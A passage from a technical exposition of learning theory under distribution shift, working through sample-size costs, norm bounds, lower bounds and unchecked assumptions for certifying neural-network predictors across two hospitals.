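Even where the running time is polynomial, as it is for one hidden layer of sigmoids with bounded inputs, it is very large. The kernel test draws m = c·(ABM)⁴·log(1/δ)/ε⁴ reference records from each hospital, for an unspecified constant c. If A = B = 10, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, then (ABM)⁴ is 10⁸ and 1/ε⁴ is 10⁴, so m is of order 10¹², more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Each of the two matrices the learner compares then has about 4 × 10²⁴ entries.

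The verification samples are larger still, at

N = c·m²·(ABC/ε⁴)·(4C·log(4/δ))^(4ℓ+1).

With m = 10¹² and C = 1, the part before the last factor is 10³⁰. For ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the last factor is about 4 million if the logarithm is to base 2. At higher degrees, this factor makes N increase sharply as the failure probability δ decreases. At ℓ = 10, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies N by more than 400 million.

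Even with this many samples, the theorem only guarantees an excess error of at most 5ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.5, which is too large to be useful when outcomes lie between −1 and 1. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.1, the learner has to run the algorithm with ε = 0.02. Since m grows like 1/ε⁴ and N like 1/ε¹², this multiplies m by 625 and N by about 240 million.

The factor M⁴ also matters if the outcomes are unbounded. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that it is enough to bound some moment of the outcomes above the second, because the learner can then clip extreme outcomes. If the average fourth power of the outcomes is at most Y, the clipping point is M = √Y/ε. The size of the reference sample then grows like 1/ε⁸ instead of 1/ε⁴.

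For a single ReLU, the formulas also show that the table of running times is a poor guide to the actual computation required. At ε = 0.01 on the unit ball, the degree is only 14, whereas setting the hidden constant to 1 gives 100. But with A = 15 and B of about 4 × 10⁹, the published formula gives m of about 10⁵¹, compared with a factor of 10³⁰ in the table.

These are all untuned worst-case bounds. Chandrasekaran and colleagues aimed to prove that the running time is polynomial and did not try to minimise the powers or constants. A rough calculation suggests how much the bounds might be improved. Suppose the learner uses only 1,000 reference patients from each hospital, and the 2,000 features behave like independent Gaussians. When nothing has shifted, the measured ratio ρ differs from 1 by roughly √(2,000/N). With A = B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the published threshold allows ρ to exceed 1 by only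 0.000002, so N has to be about 5 × 10¹⁴. The same soundness argument supports a looser threshold of 0.3ε/√(AB), which allows an excess of 0.003 and reduces N to about 200 million. However, 1,000 reference patients are far too few for the published proof, so an accepted predictor would have no guarantee.

### Networks of realistic size

Now take a network with ten weight matrices and 1,000 units in each hidden layer. With W = 2, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and inputs in the unit ball, the degree is

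2⁹ · 1,000 · √1,000 / 0.1 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸.

The bound on B is then a number with more than a billion digits.

This example is odd, though, because W limits the total absolute value of all the weights after the first layer. With W = 2 and about 8 million such weights, their average absolute value is at most 0.00000025. The nine later matrices share the total of 2, so the product of their individual sums is at most (2/9)⁹, or about 0.0000013. Multiplying by √1,000 for the first layer gives a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.00004 for the network. Its output is therefore nearly constant over the ball, and a polynomial of degree 0 approximates it to well within 0.1. The formula gives 1.6 × 10⁸ because it uses the whole total as the limit for each matrix.

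The example makes more sense if 2 limits each matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03 has a spectral norm of about 1.9. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use W in this part of their proof only to bound the spectral norms, so the product of the spectral norms can replace W^(t−1). The degree of 1.6 × 10⁸ then applies to a plausible class of networks. If W is kept, 8 million weights of size 0.03 make W equal to 240,000 and W⁹ about 10⁴⁸.

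The number of moments also grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and about 10¹⁰ distinct second moments. Storing these at four bytes each takes about 45 gigabytes, which is feasible, but the third moments would take more than 2 petabytes. In practice, the moment test for such images would have to stop at order 2, which is only enough to compare linear functions.

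The kernel test avoids listing moments, but it depends on the radius of the ball. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) put the largest absolute pixel value in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at about 2.6 after normalisation. An image of this size can therefore have a length of up to about 1,000, which raises the degree from 1.6 × 10⁸ to 1.6 × 10¹¹.

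### The norms of trained networks

For a network with Lipschitz constant G, Jackson's theorem gives a degree of about GRk/ε, so measuring G in a trained network gives a rough estimate of the degree the theory would need. Computing G exactly is hard, so researchers usually use an upper bound. The simplest is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives for feedforward networks with 1-Lipschitz activations. This product is never larger than the bound based on W, because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

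The product can still be much too high. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this bound holds for every 1-Lipschitz activation and makes little use of the fact that ReLU and sigmoid slopes always lie between 0 and 1. A finite sample of data gives a lower bound, and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses both bounds to give a range for the true constant.

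Gonon and colleagues measured a related quantity, the path norm, for image classifiers called ResNets. They multiply the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output, then add up the products. The total limits how much the outputs can change when no pixel changes by more than one unit. For layered networks, it is at most the product of the layers' largest row sums of absolute weights, so it usually gives a tighter bound than one based on W.

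A standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the four deeper ResNets tested, the calculation overflowed single-precision arithmetic, which can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. The ResNet-18 figure combines 1,000 outputs, but even a thousandth of it would give a degree above 10²⁸ at ε = 0.1 and R = k = 1.

These values are probably far above the true Lipschitz constants, because the path norm is computed as if one input could activate every path at once. Gonon and colleagues also reduced the path norm by repeatedly removing small weights and retraining. After 19 rounds of this pruning, it had fallen to about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate than the original.

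A useful guarantee requires only that some network in the class has low error at both hospitals, so it may still be possible when one trained network has a large norm. It depends on whether networks with small norms can perform as well as ordinary ones.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by limiting the weight matrices throughout training. They compared two feedforward networks that were both about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The ordinary network had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8 and the constrained one had a bound of 15.2, so ordinary training produced a bound about 500 times larger than this accuracy required.

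These bounds compare root mean squares per entry. To compare lengths instead, we divide the bounds by about 17.5 for 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, which gives 435 and 0.87. Suppose the first layer has 256 units, as in the networks that Newhouse and colleagues used to compare methods of limiting the weights. If each image has a root mean square of at most 1, its length is at most about 55. At ε = 0.1, the degree is then about 62 million for the ordinary network and 120,000 for the constrained one. The constraint greatly reduces the degree, but 120,000 is still far too high to be practical.

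The constraint reduced the accuracy of language models. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. The theorems above don't cover transformers. Standard attention, which combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues changed the attention formula and removed the usual normalisation layers.

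With a Lipschitz bound of 10, Newhouse and colleagues' model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for a well-tuned unconstrained model. To match that accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text. They say the bound may be loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

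A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare's works under a strict bound of less than 2, reached 60% accuracy and a lower validation loss than a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

For a certified learner, a limit on G that excludes all the networks that predict well would likewise raise opt and λ.

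## Which part of the cost is unavoidable

The exponential running times could come from a weak method or from a hard problem. A lower bound can show that the problem is hard by ruling out faster algorithms of some broad kind. Most lower bounds for neural networks concern ordinary learning, where the training and test data come from the same distribution, and only some of them apply to TDS learners.

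### Using a TDS learner for ordinary learning

Anyone with a TDS learner can use it for ordinary learning by drawing two samples from hospital A, deleting the outcomes from one and presenting it as hospital B's records. The inputs in both samples come from the same distribution, so the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ. Since λ = 2·opt when B is a copy of A, the predictor's error is at most 3·opt + ε. TDS learning is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning with error 3·opt + ε.

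When opt is zero, 3·opt + ε and opt + ε both equal ε, so hardness results for noise-free outcomes apply to both. With noisy outcomes, lower bounds are usually proved for opt + ε, and they apply to 3·opt + ε only if the problem stays hard when the learner is allowed three times the optimal error.

### Noisy outcomes and one ReLU

The main result for noisy outcomes concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages instead of single records. Each query is a function of the record and the outcome, with values between −1 and 1, and the answer is the function's average to within a tolerance τ. Estimating an average that precisely takes about 1/τ² records. Moment methods, spectral methods and local search can all work with such queries.

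In *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) study a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs. They use the mean squared error without taking the root, so their optimum OPT is opt². They show that reaching OPT + ε takes at least d^(c/ε^c′) queries of tolerance d^(−c/ε^c′), for some constants c and c′, as long as ε is not too small relative to d. This matches the known running time of d^poly(1/ε), up to the power of 1/ε. Earlier lower bounds were only d^Ω(log(1/ε)), and their hard examples could not give a stronger bound because known algorithms solve them in about that time.

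The proof uses a pattern hidden in an unknown direction. For example, let v be a vector of length 1, and let the outcome be 1 if |v·x| is between about 0.509 and 1.595, and −1 otherwise. For Gaussian x, the average outcome is zero, and so is the average of the outcome times any product of up to three coordinates of x, just as if the outcome were a coin flip. Yet the predictor 0.157·max(0, v·x) has a mean squared error of about 0.988, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. To find v from averages of this kind, the learner needs products of at least four coordinates, and with 100 coordinates there are about 4.4 million products of exactly four.

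Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for every k, some function with values ±1 averages to zero when multiplied by any power of its input up to k, but still correlates with a ReLU. This function can be placed along any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so a statistical-query algorithm, which sees only averages over the data, needs about d^Ω(k) queries or comparable precision to find it. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) independently proves similar bounds by a different method, as well as superpolynomial bounds for every non-polynomial activation, including the sigmoid. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) proves hardness from a cryptographic assumption, without restricting the algorithm to averages.

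None of this makes TDS learning of one ReLU hard, because the hard examples are no longer hard when the error bound includes a factor of 3. In the example above, opt is at most √0.988 ≈ 0.994 and close to that value, so 3·opt is nearly 3. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1, which is well within the bound.

Other examples with Gaussian inputs won't help either. *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that reaches a mean squared error of (1 + γ)·OPT + ε for any γ above 0, in time poly(d^poly(1/γ), 1/ε). Setting γ = 8 gives 9·OPT, whose square root is 3·opt. Ordinary learning to within 3·opt + ε therefore takes polynomial time for one ReLU, so the reduction gives no superpolynomial lower bound.

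### A polynomial-time certificate for one ReLU

For one ReLU, a short calculation gives a polynomial-time certificate with a slightly weaker bound. Suppose A's inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and x and −x are equally likely, as with standard Gaussian inputs. Write f_w(x) = max(0, w·x), which equals (w·x + |w·x|)/2. When we average f_w(x)·x, the part with the absolute value cancels between x and −x, and the other part gives w/2. The learner can therefore estimate the weights by

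ŵ = 2·E[y·x],

an average over A's labelled records. Noise in the outcomes shifts this estimate by a limited amount. Because the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, the average of (y − f_w(x))·x has length at most error_D(f_w), so

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ 2·error_D(f_w) for every w.

At hospital B, f_ŵ(x) and f_w(x) differ by at most |(ŵ − w)·x|. Let μ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of B's second moments. The root mean square of the difference at B is then at most √μ·‖ŵ − w‖. The learner accepts only if μ is at most slightly above 1. After clipping, and apart from a sampling error that the learner can make as small as ε,

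error_D′(f_ŵ) ≤ error_D′(f_w) + 2·error_D(f_w).

If w belongs to the ReLU that attains λ, the right-hand side is at most 2λ. The second of the three networks in the earlier table had errors of 0.12 at A and 0.15 at B. If those networks were single ReLUs, the right-hand side would be 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.39, compared with 0.37 for opt + λ.

The test compares only second moments, and 100 inputs have 5,050 of them. With outcomes between −1 and 1, 160,000 labelled records keep the typical sampling error in ŵ at or below 0.05. The moment test's cost factor was about 10²⁰⁰ for the same number of inputs and ε = 0.1. The moment test covers many more training distributions and guarantees opt + λ + ε, but most of its cost is avoidable for one ReLU with Gaussian inputs.

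Klivans and colleagues use a similar approach for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Their learner estimates the halfspace's direction from A's data, then checks that nearby halfspaces rarely disagree on B's records. It runs in polynomial time and has an error of O(λ) + ε. But for networks with several ReLUs, the average of y·x gives only a weighted sum of the first-layer weight vectors, so the calculation above does not identify the network.

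### Noise-free outcomes

Learning can be much easier without noise. Researchers believe that, with noise, learning a halfspace on Gaussian inputs to error opt + ε takes time d^Ω(1/ε²), but Klivans and colleagues give a TDS learner for noise-free halfspaces that runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)). The gap is larger for parity functions, which indicate whether a fixed set of ±1 inputs contains an odd number of −1s. Learning them with noise seems to take nearly exponential time in d, while noise-free TDS learning takes time polynomial in d/ε.

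For deeper networks, even noise-free learning is hard. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka prove a superpolynomial statistical-query lower bound for ReLU networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs. They convert hard problems on the corners of a hypercube into problems with Gaussian inputs. This conversion also gives hardness under cryptographic assumptions. Since opt is zero, the reduction applies without loss.

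| Class, with Gaussian inputs | Error required | Lower bound for ordinary learning | Does it carry over to TDS learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU | opt + ε, noisy | d^poly(1/ε) | No, 3·opt + ε takes polynomial time |
| One unit with any non-polynomial activation | opt + ε, noisy | Superpolynomial | Only if it survives the factor of 3 |
| Halfspaces | opt + ε, noisy | d^Ω(1/ε²) | No, a constant multiple of opt takes polynomial time |
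| ReLU networks with two hidden layers | ε, noise-free | Superpolynomial | Yes |

The last row rules out a statistical-query TDS learner whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the network and 1/ε together. The hard networks grow with the number of inputs, so the bound leaves open how much of the running time is necessary for a small network. It doesn't show that the running time for a network of fixed size must be exponential in 1/ε, or that each added layer must square it.

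### When certification itself is expensive

The reduction can only show that TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning. Klivans and colleagues also prove that it can be much harder, even without noise. One of their examples is the class of monotone functions, which have d inputs and a label, each −1 or 1. Raising an input never lowers the label. With uniform inputs, ordinary learners take time of about 2^√d, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε. Once d is large enough, a TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) training records or at least that many test records.

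The proof compares two situations. In one, every label is −1 and B is a copy of A, so the learner has to accept and predict mostly −1. In the other, B's patients come from a hidden pool of 2^(0.1d) records drawn at random from A's distribution. The label is 1 for every patient whose inputs are all at least as high as the corresponding inputs of some record in the pool, and −1 for everyone else. This rule is monotone and labels all of B's patients 1, so the learner has to reject or predict mostly 1.

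The learner almost never receives data that distinguish these situations. The probability that a random training patient is at least as high as a given pool member in every input is (3/4)^d, so all the training labels are almost certainly −1. The test records look like fresh draws from A unless the same pool member appears twice. With d = 1,000 and 2⁴⁰ test records (about a trillion), the chance of a repeat is below one in a million.

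An ordinary learner can avoid this difficulty by predicting −1 everywhere, which is correct for nearly all of A's patients. The pool matters only when B's patients come from it.

Klivans and colleagues obtain the same bound of 2^(0.04d) for convex sets with Gaussian inputs. In high dimensions, nearly all patients lie in a thin shell. Their proof uses a ball just inside the shell and the smallest convex set containing both the ball and the pool. Each pool member adds a narrow spike to the ball, and a new training patient almost never falls inside a spike.

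Networks with bounded weights can use the same trick only on a small scale. Suppose units may have thresholds, and take a pool of k patients z with d Gaussian inputs each. The network

f(x) = Σ (2/√d)·max(0, z·x/‖z‖ − √d/2), summed over the pool,

is about 1 for everyone in the pool and 0 for almost any new patient. Its output weights add up to 2k/√d. If W limits that sum, the pool can have at most W√d/2 members, which is 158 for d = 1,000 and W = 10. The same person is then likely to appear twice within about 15 test records.

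Results on testing distributions also suggest that the number of records is not the obstacle for networks. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies how to decide whether an unknown distribution equals a reference distribution or differs from it in the average of some function in a class. The results cover only functions with two values. If the class has VC dimension v, O(v/ε²) records are enough for a fixed failure probability. The number is polynomial even for the class of all circuits up to a fixed polynomial size. Searching through the class can still take exponential time.

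For a particular reference distribution, Bun and colleagues give a sharper bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can match random labels on m records. If this complexity is at most ε/16, about m records plus a number of order 1/ε² are enough. If it is above 4ε, a tester needs at least on the order of √m records. The square root comes from repeated records, as in the proof for monotone functions.

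They also prove that testing is no harder than testable learning, in which there is no shift but the learner may reject if its inputs violate an assumption. To test a distribution, the tester labels its records 1 and the reference records 0, then gives the learner an equal mixture of both. The lowest classification error in the class is then ½ minus half the largest difference in averages, so the learner's error shows whether the distributions differ. The converse they prove requires a learner that can request the label of any input.

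TDS learning needs a test against a different class, the functions that mark where two predictors disagree. Bun and colleagues leave open which classes and reference distributions have efficient testers, so their results do not show whether certification requires extra computation for neural networks. Since Chandrasekaran and colleagues already match the best ordinary learners for bounded inputs, any large gap is more likely to appear with Gaussian inputs, where ordinary learners can be much faster.

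### Faster algorithms for Gaussian inputs

*Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, by Chen, Klivans and Meka, gives an algorithm for learning noise-free ReLU networks of any depth. Its running time is a fixed polynomial in the number of inputs, times a potentially enormous factor that depends on the network's size and weights and on the required accuracy. The algorithm repeatedly selects records by their outcomes and looks for directions in which the selected inputs vary unusually. These directions reveal the space spanned by the first-layer weight vectors, which reduces the problem to the dimension of that space.

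Chen, Dou and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns networks with one hidden layer of k ReLUs in polynomial time for every fixed k, in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023). Diakonikolas and Kane improved the running time to (dk/ε)^O(k) in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2024). With k = 2, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constant set to 1, this bound is 4 million. Neither algorithm tests for distribution shift.

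A suitable test seems possible when the outcomes are noise-free. Suppose the ordinary learner returns a network f̂ of the same kind as the true network f, and both have Lipschitz constant at most G. Their difference depends on at most 2k directions. If it were as large as η at some point within radius R, it would be at least η/2 throughout a ball of radius η/(4G) around that point. Gaussian inputs land in such a ball with probability roughly (η/G)^(2k)·exp(−R²/2), ignoring factors that depend only on k. So if the learner's error at A is well below η times the square root of this probability, f̂ is within η of f everywhere inside radius R.

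The test must then limit the share of B's patients outside that radius. As in the moment test, matching moments up to order log(M/ε) does this for every set of directions at once, with R² of order k + log(M/ε). For fixed k, G and M, the required accuracy at A is a fixed power of ε, so the ordinary learner still runs in polynomial time. Comparing the moments takes time d^O(log(1/ε)), far less than d^poly(1/ε). Klivans and colleagues similarly combine accurate recovery with logarithmic-order moments for general halfspaces.

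This argument is only a sketch, and it fails when the outcomes are noisy. Noise alone may leave several quite different networks with nearly the same error at A, so the learner can no longer reduce its distance from the best network to a high power of ε.

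## What acceptance and rejection leave unchecked

The learner's test compares the records of two hospitals. The proven bound also depends on conditions the test doesn't check, including some about outcomes at hospital B that nobody has seen. If a condition needed for soundness fails, B may receive an accepted predictor whose error exceeds the bound. If the condition is needed only for completeness, the learner may reject without good reason, leaving B without a usable predictor.

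### The assumptions one by one

| Assumption | Does soundness need it? | Does completeness need it? | Can the data check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's inputs lie in a known ball (kernel test) | Yes | Yes | They can refute it but not prove it |
| A's inputs are hypercontractive (kernel test) | No | Yes | Not directly |
| A's inputs have strictly subexponential tails (moment test) | Yes | Yes | No |
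| A's outcomes are bounded | Yes | No | They can refute it but not prove it |
| B's outcomes are bounded | Yes | No | No |
| λ is small | No | No | No |
| The networks obey the weight bound | Yes | No | Nothing to check, because the analyst chooses it |

The kernel algorithm assumes that A's records lie inside the ball. If 10,000 records are checked and all lie inside, the share outside is probably below 0.03%. The theorem requires this share to be zero, because the proof doesn't clip its polynomials at A. Some inputs satisfy the assumption by construction. For example, a pixel's brightness can't exceed the sensor's maximum.

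Hypercontractivity is a condition on every polynomial and every moment, so no sample can establish it. But the analyst can test completeness directly by drawing two samples from A and giving the learner one of them as if it came from B. If the learner accepts in all of 59 such runs, each with fresh records, the analyst can be 95% confident that its rejection probability is below 5%.

The tail assumption is harder to replace. In the earlier example with exponential tails, inputs beyond ±10 added more than 3 million to a polynomial's mean square, yet only about a third of 10,000-record samples contain such an input. One alternative is to compare A's sample with a reference distribution. The soundness proof uses light tails only to keep certain averages over the samples small, so a learner designed for standard Gaussian inputs should be able to check A's sample moments against the Gaussian ones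 and reject if they differ.

Neither proof assumes that λ is small, and A's data give only a lower bound on it, since λ is at least opt. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that giving more weight to A's patients who resemble B's, a common remedy for shift, can make λ larger.

For example, suppose all outcomes are 1 or −1, 1% of A's patients are over 80, and a recording error has flipped the sign of their outcomes. A network that predicts the true outcomes has an error of √(0.01·4) = 0.2 at A and zero at B, so λ is at most 0.2. If 80% of B's patients are over 80 and the analyst reweights A's data to match, λ rises to √(0.8·4) ≈ 1.8. The inputs now match, and the analyst cannot detect the problem from the available data.

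If the analyst sets the weight bound so low that it excludes the best networks, any resulting rise in opt shows up in A's data, but a rise in λ doesn't.

Both theorems also assume that the sampled records are drawn independently from the same source as the patients B will treat later. A certificate based on January's records doesn't cover July's patients if the patient mix has changed.

### Why B's outcomes need a limit

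Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit on B's outcomes is necessary. In their construction, the class contains the linear functions w·x with w of length at most 1. Every record at A is the zero vector, with outcome 0. The same holds at B for all but one patient in a million. That patient's record is 1,000·w for some w of length 1, and the outcome is either 1,000 or 0.

If the outcome is 1,000, the function w·x is correct for every patient at both hospitals. If it is 0, the function that always predicts 0 is correct. In both cases opt and λ are zero, so the guarantee requires an error of at most ε.

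A sample of 10,000 records from B misses the rare patient with probability 0.99 and then looks exactly like a sample from A. Completeness requires the learner to accept a copy of A, so the learner accepts B almost as often. Its predictor gives the rare patient some value v. The mean squared error is v²/1,000,000 if the true outcome is 0 and (1,000 − v)²/1,000,000 if it is 1,000. The larger of these errors is smallest at v = 500, where both are 0.25, or 0.5 in root mean square. No learner with a failure probability below ¼ can guarantee a smaller error from this sample.

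Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. A sample of 10 million records would contain about ten of these patients, but the same argument still applies at that sample size if one patient in 100 billion has an outcome of about 316,000. In both cases, the average squared outcome at B is at most 1.

If the limit on that average is Y instead, the unavoidable mean squared error is Y/4. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state Y/4 as the excess error, but they define error as a root mean square, so the figure should be √Y/2. At Y = 100, always predicting 0 has an error of at most 10, so 25 can't be a lower limit.

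Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the argument also applies to single ReLUs and other classes with unbounded outputs. The outputs of sigmoid networks, however, never exceed W in absolute value, so the learner can clip its predictions at W instead of M. The soundness proof of the kernel test then holds without any limit on B's outcomes. Extreme outcomes at B raise the error of every network there, and therefore raise λ.

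For the other classes, the learner can clip extreme outcomes, as long as some moment above the second is limited. Suppose the average fourth power is at most 1 at both hospitals. A one-in-a-million patient can then have an outcome of at most about 32, which adds only 0.001 to the mean square. Clipping at M causes a mean squared change of at most

E[y²; |y| > M] ≤ E[y⁴]/M² ≤ 1/M².

With M = 10, this is 0.01, or 0.1 in root mean square, so for ε = 0.1 the learner can clip outcomes at 10.

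Clipping can change each of the four errors in the guarantee by up to ε: the predictor's error at B, the error in opt and the two errors in λ. Adding the algorithm's own ε makes the total excess 5ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give 4ε, which seems to leave out one of these terms. To get a total of 0.1, the learner has to use ε = 0.02 and clip at 50.

The result also holds under a moment condition only slightly stronger than a bounded second moment, but the clipping point can then be extremely high. If we know only that the average of y²·ln(1 + |y|) is at most 1, the clipping point for ε = 0.1 is about 10⁴³.

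Nobody can check any of these limits in B without outcomes from B. Sometimes the definition of the outcome guarantees a limit, as with a health score from −1 to 1, but it does not bound the cost of a treatment.

### An average over all patients

Soundness limits only the average error over B's patients, so the prediction for any one of them can still be badly wrong. Suppose the certified error is 0.4, which means the mean squared error is at most 0.16, and all outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1. A single prediction can then be off by at most 2, for a squared error of 4. The bound therefore allows 4% of the patients to receive the worst possible prediction if all the other predictions are perfect.

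For a group that makes up a share q of B's patients, the bound implies an error of at most 0.4/√q. This is 0.8 for a quarter of the patients and 2 for a group of 4%, which is too high to rule out any error rate.

If the records show who belongs to the group, B can run the test on that group alone and get a separate bound. This requires enough records from the group, and the group's λ may be larger than the λ for the whole hospital.

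### Harmless shifts that lead to rejection

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical. Suppose A's inputs are standard Gaussian and B's are the same, except that one input is mistyped as 100 for one patient in a million. If outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1, these patients can add at most 0.000004 to the mean squared error. But they raise the average fourth power of that input from 3 to 103, so the moment test rejects B once its sample includes one of them.

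*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* measures such shifts by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under two distributions. Moment matching up to order k can reject a distribution at a distance of only ε/d^O(k). In the typing-error example, the distance is about one in a million.

Larger shifts can be harmless too. Suppose B treats the same kinds of patients as A, but only the women, who make up half of A's patients. Any mean square is then at most twice as large at B as at A, so the kernel test's ratio ρ is at most about 2. The learner still rejects, because its threshold is barely above 1.

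It could instead report a weaker bound. In the soundness proof, the distance between the fitted predictor and the benchmark grows by a factor of at most √ρ from A to B. In the earlier three-network example, that distance was at most 0.22 at A and the benchmark network's error at B was 0.15. With ρ = 2, the bound is 0.15 + √2·0.22 ≈ 0.46 plus a few multiples of ε, compared with 0.37 when nothing has shifted. This version covers real-valued networks with bounded inputs, but it doesn't help with typing errors, because a few extreme records can make ρ very large.

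The tolerant algorithms remove extreme records. They look for a polynomial whose mean square is much larger at B than at A, then find a threshold above which its squared values are far more common at B. They discard B's records above the threshold and repeat the search. In the typing-error example, x² is such a polynomial, and discarding records with |x| > 30 removes the faulty ones without affecting any realistic sample from A.

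When the search ends, every polynomial up to the chosen degree has a mean square on B's remaining records that is at most 200/α times its mean square at A, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The share of A's patients whom the same rules would remove is at most α times the total variation distance, plus ε/2. The learner rejects only if it discards too many of B's records, so it accepts any shift whose total variation distance is at most of order ε.

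Stavropoulos also describes "universal" learners for halfspaces that accept some much larger shifts. B's inputs must have bounded fourth moments in every direction and must not concentrate in thin slabs. The learner checks that the mean square is not too large in any direction, instead of matching moments.

Both approaches are for classification with labels of 1 and −1, so neither directly covers real-valued networks. The filtering theorem concerns only polynomials, not labels, so it should carry over to networks that polynomials approximate, but the constant is a problem. Since α is below 1, the distance between the two predictors could grow by a factor of more than √200 ≈ 14. In the hospital example, this gives 14·0.22 ≈ 3.1, which is more than the largest possible error of 2.

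### Abstaining on single patients

A learner could also decline to predict for unusual patients. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner outputs a classifier and a selector that decides which patients get a prediction. Only a small share of B's patients may receive a wrong prediction, and the selector may turn away at most a share η of A's patients.

These limits are still averages. If the selector accepts 2% of B's patients and 1% of B's patients receive a wrong prediction, half of the predictions B receives are wrong.

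The filter in *Tolerant Algorithms* also provides a selector, since its removal rules apply to any new record. When one function in the class labels every patient correctly at both hospitals, the filter works even if an adversary has chosen B's records, whereas the kernel and moment tests require those records to be independent draws.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known bound on the share of B's patients who receive a wrong prediction:

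λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the two errors that add up to λ. Suppose λ_train is 2%, λ_test is 3% and opt is 1%. If the selector may turn away 10% of A's patients, the bound is 33% + ε. If it may turn away half of them, the bound falls to 9% + ε. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some trade-off is unavoidable, because in simple examples either the error or the rejection rate is at least of order √λ_train.

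The new filter compares averages of polynomials separately over the patients whom the classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. It removes records from B when one of these averages is much larger at B than at A. This limits only the ratio of the two averages, because the filter can't require them to match. For example, suppose A's single input is uniform between −1 and 1, B's is uniform between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels positive inputs 1. The classifier then labels half of A's patients 1 and all of B's. A selector that keeps most of A's patients must keep nearly all of B's, so the shares labelled 1 can't become equal.

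This filter requires only a small average gap between the sandwiching polynomials around each classifier, whereas the earlier filter required a small average squared gap. For DNF formulas, which join AND-clauses with OR, the running time with uniform inputs falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s), where s is the formula's size. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues show that the weaker condition is also enough for a tolerant TDS learner.

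The theorem doesn't cover networks with real-valued predictions. Its proof divides the mistakes into patients labelled 1 who should be labelled 0 and patients labelled 0 who should be labelled 1, and mistakes in real-valued predictions don't divide this way.

### Rejecting hospitals and rejecting patients

A learner that can abstain on individual patients can also reject a whole hospital, so PQ learning is at least as hard as TDS learning. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* proves the converse for classifiers when the learner assumes nothing about A's inputs and one function in the class labels every patient at both hospitals.

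The proof builds a selector from a TDS learner. If the TDS learner accepts, the selector accepts everyone. If it rejects, it has distinguished m of B's records from m of A's. If we replace A's records with B's one at a time, some single replacement must change the rejection probability by at least about 1/m, which gives a weak way to tell one of B's records from one of A's.

The construction repeats this inside smaller and smaller regions of the input space. It stops dividing a region when the TDS learner accepts there or when nearly all the region's records come from one hospital. The selector rejects patients in regions where nearly all the records come from B.

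Earlier work showed that PQ learning of halfspaces without assumptions on A's inputs is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas from random examples, a long-standing open problem. The equivalence extends this hardness to TDS learning, even for halfspaces with a margin, where no input lies close to the boundary. Efficient TDS learners for halfspaces must therefore make assumptions about A's inputs.

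The theorem is for labels of 1 and −1, but its hardness result probably extends to some real-valued networks. Two ReLUs with slopes of order 1/γ, plus a constant, can match a halfspace exactly at every input at least γ from the boundary. An efficient TDS learner for such networks, with no assumption on A's inputs and a running time polynomial in 1/γ, would therefore also learn halfspaces with margin γ.

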